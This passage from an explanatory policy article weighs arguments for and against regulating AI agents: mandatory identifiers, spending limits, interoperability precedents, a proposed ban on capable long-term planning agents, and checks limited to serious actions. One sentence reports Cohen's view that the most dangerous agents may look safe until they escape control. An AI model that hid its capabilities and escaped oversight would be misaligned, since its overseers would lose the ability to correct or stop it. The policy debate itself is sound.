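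Oswal and Cadeddu, whose company builds such controls, also concede that a system that covers only known agents "governs the compliant subset, which is not the interesting one". They are writing about agents inside companies, but the point applies even more to criminals. The attacker who broke into South Korean financial firms is unlikely to have registered the agents first. Mandatory identifiers could therefore expose honest users to surveillance while doing little to help find criminals.

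Supporters reply that many harms come from mistakes and carelessness, and that some controls work without a wrongdoer's cooperation. For example, a bank's spending limit applies to a scammer's agent too. Rules can also help small companies compete. Tech Policy Press compares the data-sharing approach behind Warner's bill to two earlier measures that helped new competitors: a 1968 decision that made US telephone monopolies let customers connect other companies' devices, and a 1996 law that let people keep their phone numbers when they changed provider. A similar rule for agents could limit the power of large platforms, although small developers would still have to pay for the records the bill requires.

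A lack of rules also causes problems. The Center for Data Innovation says that companies selling through agents already face regulatory uncertainty. Large companies can pay lawyers to deal with that uncertainty, too.

### Objections that conflict

Cohen and those who want to wait disagree about whether society will get a chance to learn from its mistakes. Waiting makes sense if early failures are small, such as an unwanted plane ticket or a false tip, and reveal which rules are needed. Cohen expects the most dangerous agents to look safe until they escape control, and thinks rules would then come too late.

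A ban also faces the problem of definition. "Sufficiently capable long-term planning agent" is hardly precise enough for a prohibition if "agent" is too vague for a rule about keeping logs. A computing-power threshold is clearer but would stop some harmless systems. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) proposes another measure, the sequences of actions that an agent takes on its own.

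People who say that criminals will ignore new rules can't easily also say that existing law is enough, because criminals ignore existing law too. The objection that criminals will ignore new rules is weaker against Cohen's ban, at least while training the most capable agents takes resources that governments can track.

Checking agents' actions adds to the costs that small companies complain about, but limiting the checks to a few serious actions would keep those costs down. A clinic could require evidence for actions involving controlled drugs and let its agent book appointments without it. Companies would have the most say over which actions are checked, and they would also save the most by keeping the list short.
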